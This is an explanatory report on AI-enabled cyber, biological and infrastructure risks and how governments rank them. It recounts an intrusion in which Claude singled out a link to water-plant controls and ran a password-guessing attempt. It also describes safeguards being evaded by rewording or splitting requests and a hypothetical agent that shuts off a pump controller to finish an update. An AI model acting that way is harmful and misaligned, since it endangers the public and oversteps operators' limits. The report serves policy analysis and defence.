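# Cyber, biological and critical infrastructure risks as national security priorities for AI

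## What are the cyber, biological and infrastructure risks of AI?

Cyber, biological and infrastructure risks come up repeatedly when governments test or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in several countries treat all three as matters of national security. Cyber risk is the danger that AI helps someone break into computer systems to steal from them or shut them down. Biological risk is the danger that AI helps someone turn a disease or a natural poison into a weapon. Infrastructure risk is the danger that AI contributes to the failure of power, water, hospitals, banking or another service that a whole society depends on.

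The concern arises because the same skill can be used for good or harm. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) pointed out that an AI system able to find unknown software flaws is useful both to defenders who want to repair them and to attackers who want to exploit them. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which six large AI developers support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, extends the point to science, where a system that summarises research papers might also help someone plan an attack.

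### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2026, Meserole gave Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples. The models that qualify change with each generation, so the term doesn't imply a fixed level of skill.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. For example, testers might give a model software with a planted flaw and record whether it finds the flaw unaided. They may first switch off the model's refusals, in which case the result shows what the model is able to do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which the results of tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

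*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose that 50 people in 100 complete a difficult laboratory exercise with textbooks and a search engine, and 55 in 100 complete it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is five percentage points. Someone who saw only the second group's results might greatly overestimate the danger. Uplift depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A new model may give large uplift over a search engine but almost none over last year's models, which people can already use. Policy documents use the term *marginal risk* for the danger that a release adds to what already exists.

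*Safeguards* are measures to stop users from getting harmful help from an AI model. If a user asks how to make a virus more dangerous, the model may refuse, a separate filter may block the answer, and the company may notice the request and close the account. Some companies also restrict their most capable models to approved customers. Users can sometimes get past these measures by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts, so developers use several measures together.

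Most of this protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers learned in training) of an *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then run and modify the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it, and can do little to stop them from removing its refusals. Meserole warned of a related problem with *distillation*, which is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model picks up the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and if its makers release it openly, those abilities are available to everyone.

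*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Examples of the four types of weapon are, in order, a nerve agent, a weaponised bacterium, a bomb that scatters radioactive material and an atomic bomb. *Critical infrastructure* means systems whose failure would harm a whole society, such as a regional power grid. The United States counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines *operational technology* as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low is operational technology, while the computer that prints the water bill is ordinary information technology. Besides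 factories and utilities, NIST's definition covers transport systems and building automation.

### Two routes and a target

Cyber and biological risks are defined by how harm is done, while infrastructure risks are defined by what is harmed, so the categories can overlap. An attacker can stop a power station by hacking its controls or by blowing up its transformers, and an epidemic can overwhelm hospitals and leave control rooms without staff. A cyberattack can also do harm without damaging infrastructure, as when a hacker empties a private bank account but leaves the banking system intact.

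Official and academic documents differ in whether they start from the means of attack or the target. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) classifies risks by means of attack. It says that developers and government testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), now regard a major cyber, biological or chemical terror event involving AI as a credible concern. Infrastructure is not a separate category in that list, though it could well be the target of such an attack. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) guidelines from 2024 start from infrastructure and then consider how it might be harmed, covering both physical and digital attacks, as SecurityWeek reported.

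Either approach is acceptable, but counting incidents, budgets or tests by category can lead to double counting. For example, a hacked waterworks is a single event that belongs under both "cyber" and "infrastructure".

### One attack, step by step

A water utility shows how the categories overlap. It has an office network for email, billing and maps, and a control network on which small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the pumps and valves. The two networks are often linked so that managers can see plant data at their desks. An intruder who gets into the office network could find that link, reach the controllers and interrupt the supply.

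| Step | Where AI could help | What stands in the way | Where an official would file it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the office network | Writing convincing emails, trying known weaknesses, building tools fast | Strong logins, up-to-date software, alert staff | Cyber |
| Crossing to the control equipment | Recognising industrial software, digesting its manuals | Separation between the networks, a login that holds | Cyber, and infrastructure once the control equipment is at stake |
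| Giving the controllers false commands | Writing scripts for a particular make of controller | Mechanical safety devices, the limits of the pumps and valves themselves | Infrastructure, though the evidence is digital |
| Interrupting supply | Very little | Stored water, crews who can run the plant by hand | Infrastructure and emergency response |

In practice, agencies share cases where a cyberattack targets infrastructure. In April 2026, when hackers with links to Iran were exploiting control equipment at American waterworks, the water regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), issued a joint warning with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (EPA, 2026).

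An intruder using AI has already completed the first part of this chain. In January 2026 the intruder, who is still unidentified, broke into the office network of the utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and reported its findings in *AI in the Breach*. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data that came back. Told to gather intelligence across the office network, Claude found a server linking that network to plant equipment, rated it a valuable target, researched the vendor's documentation and ran an automated attempt to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had got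 into the control network.

The methods in this case were public and familiar, but AI let the intruder build tools in hours that would once have taken days or weeks. It also helped the intruder come close to an industrial system despite showing no real knowledge of such systems. Dragos concluded that current models offer attackers no new techniques against control equipment but do make it easier for someone already inside the office network to notice that equipment. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning from NSA and four other US agencies, described hackers using AI-generated scripts against a common family of controllers. The agencies judged that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such scripts. That fits with what Dragos found, because a known technique becomes more dangerous when more people can carry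 it out. However, the hackers in the warning were scouting and preparing, and a utility's customers would not have noticed.

The obstacles at the last stage of an attack are mostly physical, and attacks with no reported use of AI show them best. Hackers struck more than 30 Minnesota water systems in late July 2026. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant, and for a time the city could supply only the water in its tower. Officials asked residents to use less water for a few hours. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the system running throughout, with no change in water level or quality. Other states had similar attacks that summer, and most of the affected utilities kept operating by switching to manual control (WaterWorld,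 *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*).

Staff can take manual control only if they know something is wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited a July advisory in which CISA described hackers altering controller logic so that a system could drift into an unsafe state without warning its operators. Water stored in a tower does not protect against a wrong chemical dose that nobody has noticed.

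### Three ways AI enters the picture

In all these examples, a person set out to do harm. Using AI as a tool for this is called *misuse*, and most official attention to hacking and weapons focuses on it. AI can also cause harm that no person intended.

An AI system may take harmful actions that no one told it to take. Suppose a utility assigns an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to update its software over a weekend. An old pump controller blocks the update, so the agent shuts the controller off to finish the job. The pumps stop, just as they would in an attack. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for more extreme cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

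AI may also fail as a component of an important system. For example, a waterworks might use AI to set the chlorine dose from sensor readings, and the software could get the dose wrong even though no one misused it and it did not exceed its instructions.

These risks need different remedies. Refusals and account bans are aimed at misuse and would not correct a wrong chlorine dose. Guarding against that error takes on-site testing, independent alarms and an operator who checks the numbers. For the weekend agent, the useful measure is a strict limit on which machines it can access. A test of hacking skill helps assess misuse and, to some extent, what an agent could do unprompted, but it is almost no help in judging how reliably a model doses chlorine. Infrastructure is the broadest of the three official concerns because misuse, model error and unprompted action by an agent can all affect it.

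Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. The Monterrey intrusion counts as misuse because a person ordered it. But according to Dragos, that person had not set out to reach industrial equipment, and Claude singled it out as a target.

Official schemes categorize these risks differently. The 2024 DHS guidelines distinguish attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. Feeding false readings to the chlorine software would be an attack on an AI system, because someone would be making the component fail deliberately. The guidelines have no separate category for an agent that acts without being told to, which would presumably count as a design failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, and counts both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions.

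### Why chemical weapons come with biological ones

Official lists seldom name biological weapons alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "biological and chemical risks" in a single section, and Casper and colleagues name chemical terrorism beside biological. This is partly because the boundary between biological and chemical weapons is blurred. Under the report's definition, a biological weapon can be a living pathogen or a toxin, which is a poison produced by an organism or synthesized by a chemist. A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used to injure or kill. Ricin, the poison in castor beans, meets both definitions.

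AI might also give much the same help in both fields, by explaining the science and supplying laboratory instructions. The main uncertainty is much the same too. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to judge how far material obstacles still hold people back. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous laboratory questions has good reason to cover both fields at once.

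Habit probably plays a part too. Governments were using the label CBRN long before they worried about AI, and they added the new risk to that existing category. SoS-VO's *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure* notes that DHS issued a separate report on AI and weapons of mass destruction alongside its infrastructure guidelines.

The worst biological attack could harm far more people than the worst chemical one. A contagious pathogen can multiply and spread from person to person, whereas a chemical can harm only the people whom the released quantity reaches.

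## Which AI risks do governments officially put first?

Almost every official list of AI risks, whether from Washington, London, Beijing or Brussels, includes hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and most include loss of control. Officials rarely rank these risks or explain how to weigh one against another. Their lists are more like shortlists, which separate a few dangers that security agencies should work on from the many they may leave alone.

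The sequence in which governments list AI risks is a poor guide to their priorities. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order named biotechnology before cybersecurity, while the Trump administration's instructions to its testing centre name cybersecurity before biosecurity, but neither document states that the sequence has any meaning.

### The American documents

The statement of policy in Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (published in the Federal Register on 1 November 2023) called for work on AI's "most pressing security risks", including those involving biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers".

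The order's central term was *dual-use foundation model*. To qualify, a model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of applications. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do:

- make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
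- enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evade human control or oversight through deception.

The definition was based on a model's capabilities, so a model met it even if its developer had added safeguards. The three examples do not include infrastructure, although the same order had listed it among the most pressing risks three pages earlier.

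The order did treat biology more strictly than anything else in one place, its reporting thresholds. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. This may reflect the models' size more than their danger, since specialist biology models need far less computing than general ones and a common threshold would probably have missed them.

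A year later, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing among agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would lead unclassified tests for risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", which includes a model's ability to carry out malicious behaviour on its own. The NSA would run classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks.

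No agency was yet in charge of classified tests for biological and chemical weapons. The Energy Department, DHS and the institute had 210 days to draft a roadmap for them, which had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. Developers would take part voluntarily in both classified and unclassified tests. The unclassified tests could also address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

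The Trump administration narrowed this list. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025)). The Commerce Department published a mandate for the centre to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". System autonomy and civil rights were no longer on the list. The centre also gained the task of checking AI systems from adversary countries for back doors (hidden ways in) and "malign foreign influence".

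The mandate does not define "demonstrable". On a natural reading, a risk is demonstrable if testers can show it with a model that exists today. Hacking easily meets that standard because testers can see whether a model breaks into a test system. Loss of control fits less well because much of the concern is about systems that nobody has built yet. Even so, the words "such as" in the mandate leave the centre free to study other risks.

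The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025, AGORA's copy) warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. CAISI would lead evaluations of these risks, working with agencies that had the relevant expertise. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems, but mainly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It told NIST to delete references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risk.

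The change of president made little difference to policy on weapons and hacking. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* noted that the plan's provision on testing frontier models matched both the CAISI announcement and Biden's memorandum. The Trump administration rejected most of its predecessor's approach to AI, so the fact that it kept these items is better evidence of their priority than any single document.

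By late October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the new name doesn't limit the centre to machines cleverer than people. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI", and it names the same three demonstrable risks.

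### Which American documents still stand

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That month he also ordered his advisers to review every action agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). The rescinded order's definition of a dual-use foundation model therefore has no force, but later documents repeat the idea behind it, that officials should judge a model by its most dangerous abilities.

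Biden's memorandum lasted longer, until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The public text does not mention biological or chemical weapons. It also does not divide testing by type of risk, though it provides for a classified annex that may do so. The NSA and the Energy Department may have kept the testing capacity they built under Biden's memorandum, but the public instruction to maintain it is no longer in force.

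The Action Plan and the CAISSI mandate both remain in place, but a cabinet secretary set the mandate, so a later secretary could rewrite it as quickly as Lutnick did. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law.

The newest American priority is narrower than any of these. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed three days before the new memorandum, classifies models as covered frontier models based on their cyber ability alone.

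### Britain's change of name

Britain narrowed the remit of its AI institute four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named national security and crime as the institute's main concerns, and announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) cited chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks he meant.

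The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Exclusions like this often show a government's choices more clearly than a list does, because almost any harm could fit under "serious risks".

Britain still counted loss of control among the risks of AI after the change. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle cited the first *International AI Safety Report* and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In contrast, the US mandate for CAISI that June did not name loss of control. UK AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (UK government). That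 wording is broad enough to cover both misuse and loss of control.

### China and the international report

China's official list is much longer. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also covers false content, manipulation of people's beliefs, discrimination, AI failures in sectors such as energy and finance, and AI escaping human control. It doesn't set hacking and weapons apart from the other risks as the American mandate does. The second version grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, so the same model could count as low risk in one setting and high risk in another.

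A second Chinese document is closer to the Western shortlists. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, proposes "red lines" on cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. It is a proposal to developers, not government policy, so it is weaker evidence of what Beijing puts first, but it shows that Chinese and Western specialists in frontier models have settled on similar dangers.

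The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and criminal use of AI-generated content under malicious use, and classifies loss of control as a malfunction. A third group covers effects on society, including jobs and human autonomy. The report is a scientific assessment and does not recommend which risks governments should address first.

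The table compares these documents with two that carry legal weight: the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with EU law, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. "No" means only that the document does not name the risk as a priority.

| Document | Cyber | Biological or chemical | Infrastructure | Loss of control | Manipulation |
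|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Yes | Yes, within CBRN | Yes, and as something to protect | Yes | No, but calls for labelling of AI-made content |
| US memorandum (2024, replaced 2026) | Yes | Yes | Something to protect | Yes, as "system autonomy" | Impersonation and harassment, as topics for guidance |
| CAISI and CAISSI mandate (2025, in force) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
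| US AI Action Plan (2025, in force) | Yes | Yes, within CBRNE | Something to protect | Research topic | Only foreign influence and deepfakes |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026, in force) | Yes, the only test | No | Something to protect | No | No |
| UK institute's remit (2025) | Yes | Yes | A place where people use AI | Yes | No, but names fraud |
| China's governance framework (2025 version) | Yes | Yes, with nuclear weapons and missiles | Yes, through failures of AI in key sectors | Yes | Yes |
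| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Yes | Yes | Under accidents | Yes | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | No separate category | Yes | Yes |
| EU code (2025) | Yes | Yes, within CBRN | Measure of harm | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Yes, if the AI acts without meaningful oversight | Yes, within CBRN | No | Yes | No |

Cyber is the only risk listed in every document in the table. Biological and chemical weapons are missing from just one, an order devoted to cybersecurity. Rival governments and two American administrations agree on these two risks.

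Governments agree much less about loss of control. Both of Biden's documents included it, as do the Chinese, British, European and Californian ones, but the present American mandate does not name it. Trump did ask leading companies in September 2026 to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, according to ABC News. As of November, the centre's written priorities still did not include loss of control.

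The Chinese and European documents treat manipulation as a major risk of AI in general. Current American documents mention it mostly as something a foreign power might do. Kyle's letter mentioned fraud but not political persuasion.

A "yes" in the table can represent very different commitments. California's entry comes from a statute, Britain's from a minister's letter and China's from non-binding guidance. The table shows how widely officials recognise a risk but doesn't measure how much they do about it.

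### Three roles for infrastructure

The entries for infrastructure vary the most because officials use the word for a category of risk, a measure of harm or something to protect.

Executive Order 14110 treated critical infrastructure in the first and third of these ways. The Energy Department had to build tools to evaluate whether a model's output could threaten critical infrastructure or energy security, or pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats. This made infrastructure a category of risk that testers could look for in a model. Another part of the order required regulators to assess whether using AI in their sectors would make those sectors more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. DHS also had to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, which became the 2024 guidelines described earlier. These last two provisions treated infrastructure as something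 to protect, including from AI that a utility had installed itself.

Later American documents nearly always treat infrastructure as something to protect. The Action Plan devoted a section to it, on the grounds that many owners have little money for security and that AI could help them defend themselves. It proposed a centre for infrastructure sectors to share warnings about AI-related threats. Executive Order 14409 names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for better cyber defences. The one partial exception is the Action Plan's instruction to check foreign AI systems already used in critical infrastructure for back doors.

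The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of using infrastructure as a measure of harm. It counts a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a "serious incident", as it does a death. The cause could be a hacker, a faulty model or an AI agent that exceeded its instructions. Officials can use this measure to judge how bad an event was, but not to identify which of a model's abilities to test beforehand.

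Biological and cyber risks have testers because laboratories can test how much a model knows about pathogens or whether it can break into a network. Since 2023, no public American mandate has required a separate test of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Assessing that risk falls partly to people who test models' hacking abilities and partly to regulators who know how a grid works but may have little contact with AI developers.

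### How to recognise a priority

Where no document ranks the risks, readers have to infer priorities from what governments do. There are several kinds of evidence, but most can be misleading.

A mandate is the most direct evidence of which AI risks a government puts first, but its wording usually leaves room for risks it doesn't name. Changes to a mandate are better evidence. The Commerce Department kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but dropped system autonomy, and that change revealed more about its preferences than either the old or new list alone.

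CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. That suggests Britain gives government testing of AI a higher priority than the United States does, at least through these two bodies. The figures aren't broken down by risk, so they don't show whether either country gives higher priority to hacking or to disease. Even a breakdown could mislead, because a laboratory study with human volunteers costs much more than an automated hacking test.

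The number of tests has a similar weakness, and secrecy makes it worse. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, joint tests with UK AISI and a draft guide to measuring uplift. Counting only these could make Chinese competition look like the centre's first concern, because an agency can publish findings about a foreign rival's model more freely than an account of how an American model helps with a weapon. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing some of its safety reports, so the public count is probably too low as well.

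New tests can show that a risk named in a mandate is also receiving practical work. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partnership began with chemical weapons, although they usually get less public attention than biological ones.

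The deadlines governments set are also useful evidence of their priorities, but they partly reflect how hard each task is. Biden's memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified cyber tests, but allowed 210 days just to plan the biological and chemical ones. That could mean cyber came first, but it could equally mean that the NSA already had the hackers and computers it needed, while biological tests raised problems of secrecy and of how other countries would see them. Executive Order 14110 gave regulators 90 days to assess the use of AI in infrastructure, and gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan and begin its tests of models. The shorter deadline doesn't show that infrastructure was Biden's top concern, because writing an assessment takes less time than building a test.

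A threshold that triggers government action is better evidence of a government's priorities than a list of dangers. Any administration can easily add a danger to a list, but a threshold commits officials to measuring something and responding to the result. Biden's reporting rule singled out biology by setting a lower computing limit for it. Trump's June 2026 order provides for a threshold on cyber ability but none on biology, although his administration's testing centre still has both in its mandate.

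## Why do governments put these risks first?

Officials usually explain their choice of AI risks in a sentence or two, if at all. Britain has given one of the fuller accounts. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the AI Security Institute's current name, the institute's staff wrote that they looked for the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that nobody else was doing. Other officials and scholars have added further reasons. Some concern the danger itself, and others concern what a government is equipped to do. A government may have good practical reasons to work on a fairly modest danger.

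### Reasons about the danger

The simplest reason is the size of the worst case. The AI Safety Institute, as it then was, picked hacking and chemical and biological weapons because they could cause "significant large-scale harm if left unchecked". In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would probably kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. There is no comparable figure for hacking, because a computer intrusion rarely kills anyone directly. It would first have to shut down a hospital, a water supply or a power grid, which helps explain why official documents so often mention infrastructure alongside hacking.

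The severity of the worst case is only part of a risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger does damage. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is far greater in a rowboat than in a liner. A terrible worst case shows only that something is a hazard, and more hazards have one than governments prioritize. Loss of control could be at least as destructive as an epidemic, yet the current American mandate leaves it out. The size of the possible harm may explain why a risk is listed, but it can't explain this omission.

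A second argument is that AI could spread expertise that few people have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that widely available AI "hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the same argument with historical examples. Al-Qaeda's anthrax laboratory and the Khan network, which sold nuclear technology, needed "rare combinations of technical expertise and radical intent", and the committee feared that AI would remove the need for experts.

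Sceptics argued that AI models only repeat what a search engine could already find. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, replied in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that a person who gets a full answer to one question is in a very different position from one who must find the pieces and will probably fail. Götting has a point about convenience, but only experiments with people can show how much it matters. In *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview by Wiblin, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that most studies had found AI gave novices little meaningful help, and that the evidence of help was stronger for people with doctorates. If so, AI is enlarging the pool of capable attackers by helping people who already have some training.

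In Righetti's model, the number of people able to engineer a virus might rise from about 89,000 to about 981,000 if future AI became a good laboratory and planning coach. Righetti also assumed that fewer than one in a million of the people in each group would try in any given year. Lack of expertise is therefore only one constraint on attacks, and in the model lack of intent is a very large one. For hacking, real cases already support the argument, including that of the Monterrey intruder, who knew little about industrial systems.

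The arguments about speed and scale apply mainly to hacking. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote of the changes they expected. Meserole told Congress that scale would also change who gets attacked. A skilled team that needs two weeks to break into a small-town utility will usually look for a richer target, but the utility may be worth attacking if software can do most of the work overnight. Faster software would save a biological attacker much less time, because the laboratory work would remain.

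Governments also worry that they cannot deter attackers they cannot identify. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treated identification as necessary but not sufficient for deterrence. A government that knows who carried out an attack may keep quiet to protect its source, or decline to punish the attacker because it wants to remain free to do the same. AI could make attackers easier or harder to identify, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). AI can sift large amounts of evidence about an intrusion, but attackers who share the same tools, or who use AI to copy each other's style, would be harder to tell apart.

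Weak deterrence was a reason to take hacking seriously long before AI, and it is not clear that AI makes deterrence stronger. Deterrence may also be weak against biological attacks, because someone willing to start an epidemic may not fear punishment even if the police were certain to find them. In both fields, weak deterrence favours measures that work before an attack, such as fixing software or restricting access to a model, over prosecution afterwards.

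### Reasons about government

Governments already have agencies and laws to deal with hacking, weapons and infrastructure. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave its main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other existing bodies. It created no new crimes, but told the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which the offender had used AI to break into a computer, under existing laws including those on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud. A government that wants to act within 30 days, as this one did, has little choice but to rely on existing agencies and laws.

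A government can have an agency for these risks and still be unprepared for them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse it was supposed to run to coordinate the search for software flaws. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, after Anthropic released Mythos in spring 2026, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks, and CISA, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later.

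Governments' access to classified information is a better reason for them to do some of the testing themselves. British staff explained in *Early lessons* that working out how a model could lead to real harm often takes highly sensitive information about particular attackers and methods. A company can test whether its model answers a question about a pathogen, but it may not know whether any group is trying to obtain that pathogen, or what missing knowledge has stopped it. The AI Security Institute hired accordingly. Its roughly 100 employees include people from British intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

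But companies know things that governments don't. IFP argued that developers keep much of what they know about frontier models secret because of competition, and that officials often receive only general briefings. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) described the reverse problem, in which knowledge of how hostile groups seek dangerous AI abilities stays behind "highly classified walls". Secret information is therefore a stronger reason for governments and companies to work together than for leaving the matter to governments. Secret information is also hard for outsiders to check. CyberScoop noted that the Five Eyes statement did not specifically cite classified sources or methods for its forecast, so readers had to judge the warning largely on public evidence.

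Officials also prefer risks that they can test, which is why the Commerce Department's mandate refers to "demonstrable risks." A test gives a company and a government something specific to discuss. They can argue about how realistic the test was, which is easier than arguing about whether the model is dangerous in general.

Agreement between political parties also matters, because testing programmes take years to build and are more likely to outlast the next election if both parties support them, though such agreement is not evidence that a danger is large. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Trump's order resembled those in Biden's rescinded one. The parties have not agreed in the same way about the manipulation of public opinion. Republicans had associated official work on misinformation with censorship. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained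 to the Commerce Department about reports that its testing centre had stopped publishing findings on content manipulation in Chinese models, which he called a critical gap (Khanna, 2026).

### Comparing cyber and biological risk

A common way to compare dangers is by *expected harm*, which is frequency multiplied by severity:

expected harm per year = events per year × harm per event

The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the calculation works.

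| Invented example | Serious cyberattacks | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 20 | 0.001, or one in 1,000 years |
| Damage per event | $500 million | $10 trillion |
| Expected damage per year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage if the epidemic is ten times likelier | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected damage if the epidemic is ten times less likely | $10 billion | $1 billion |

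On the central estimate, the two risks are equal. Kaplan and Garrick warned against relying on that figure alone, because multiplying probability by consequence makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, listing what could happen, how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes risk as a whole distribution of outcomes. *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2* (Mamuji and Etkin, 2019) gives an example of two communities with the same average loss. One loses 1% of its assets every year and can carry on indefinitely. The other has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, in which case it may never recover.

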